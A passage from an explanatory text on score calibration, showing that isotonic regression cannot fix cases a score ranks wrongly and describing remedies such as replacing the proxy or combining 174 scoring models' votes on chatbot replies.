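Every correction described so far either moves the cutoff or applies a function that never falls as the score rises, so none can separate cases that the score ranks in the wrong order or fails to distinguish. Among the six cases used to illustrate isotonic regression, a harmful one scored 0.4 and a harmless one 0.6. Isotonic regression gives both a risk of 0.5, so the system must treat them alike. AUROC for the six cases rises from 0.89 to 0.94, but only because a tie counts as half a correct pair.

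Darmon and colleagues conclude that a proxy that ranks cases poorly needs to be retrained or replaced. In two of the six uses at Meta that they describe, the checks led teams to reject every candidate proxy.

Another option is to add a second source of information. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li combined the votes of 174 scoring models on which of two chatbot replies was better, then calibrated the result. Keeping all 174 gave a log loss (a penalty for confident mistakes) of 0.006, compared with 0.013 for the five most accurate. Even a model that is wrong 70% of the time can help, because reversing its votes makes it right 70% of the time. Identifying such a model requires labelled cases, and combining models helps little if they all make the same mistakes.
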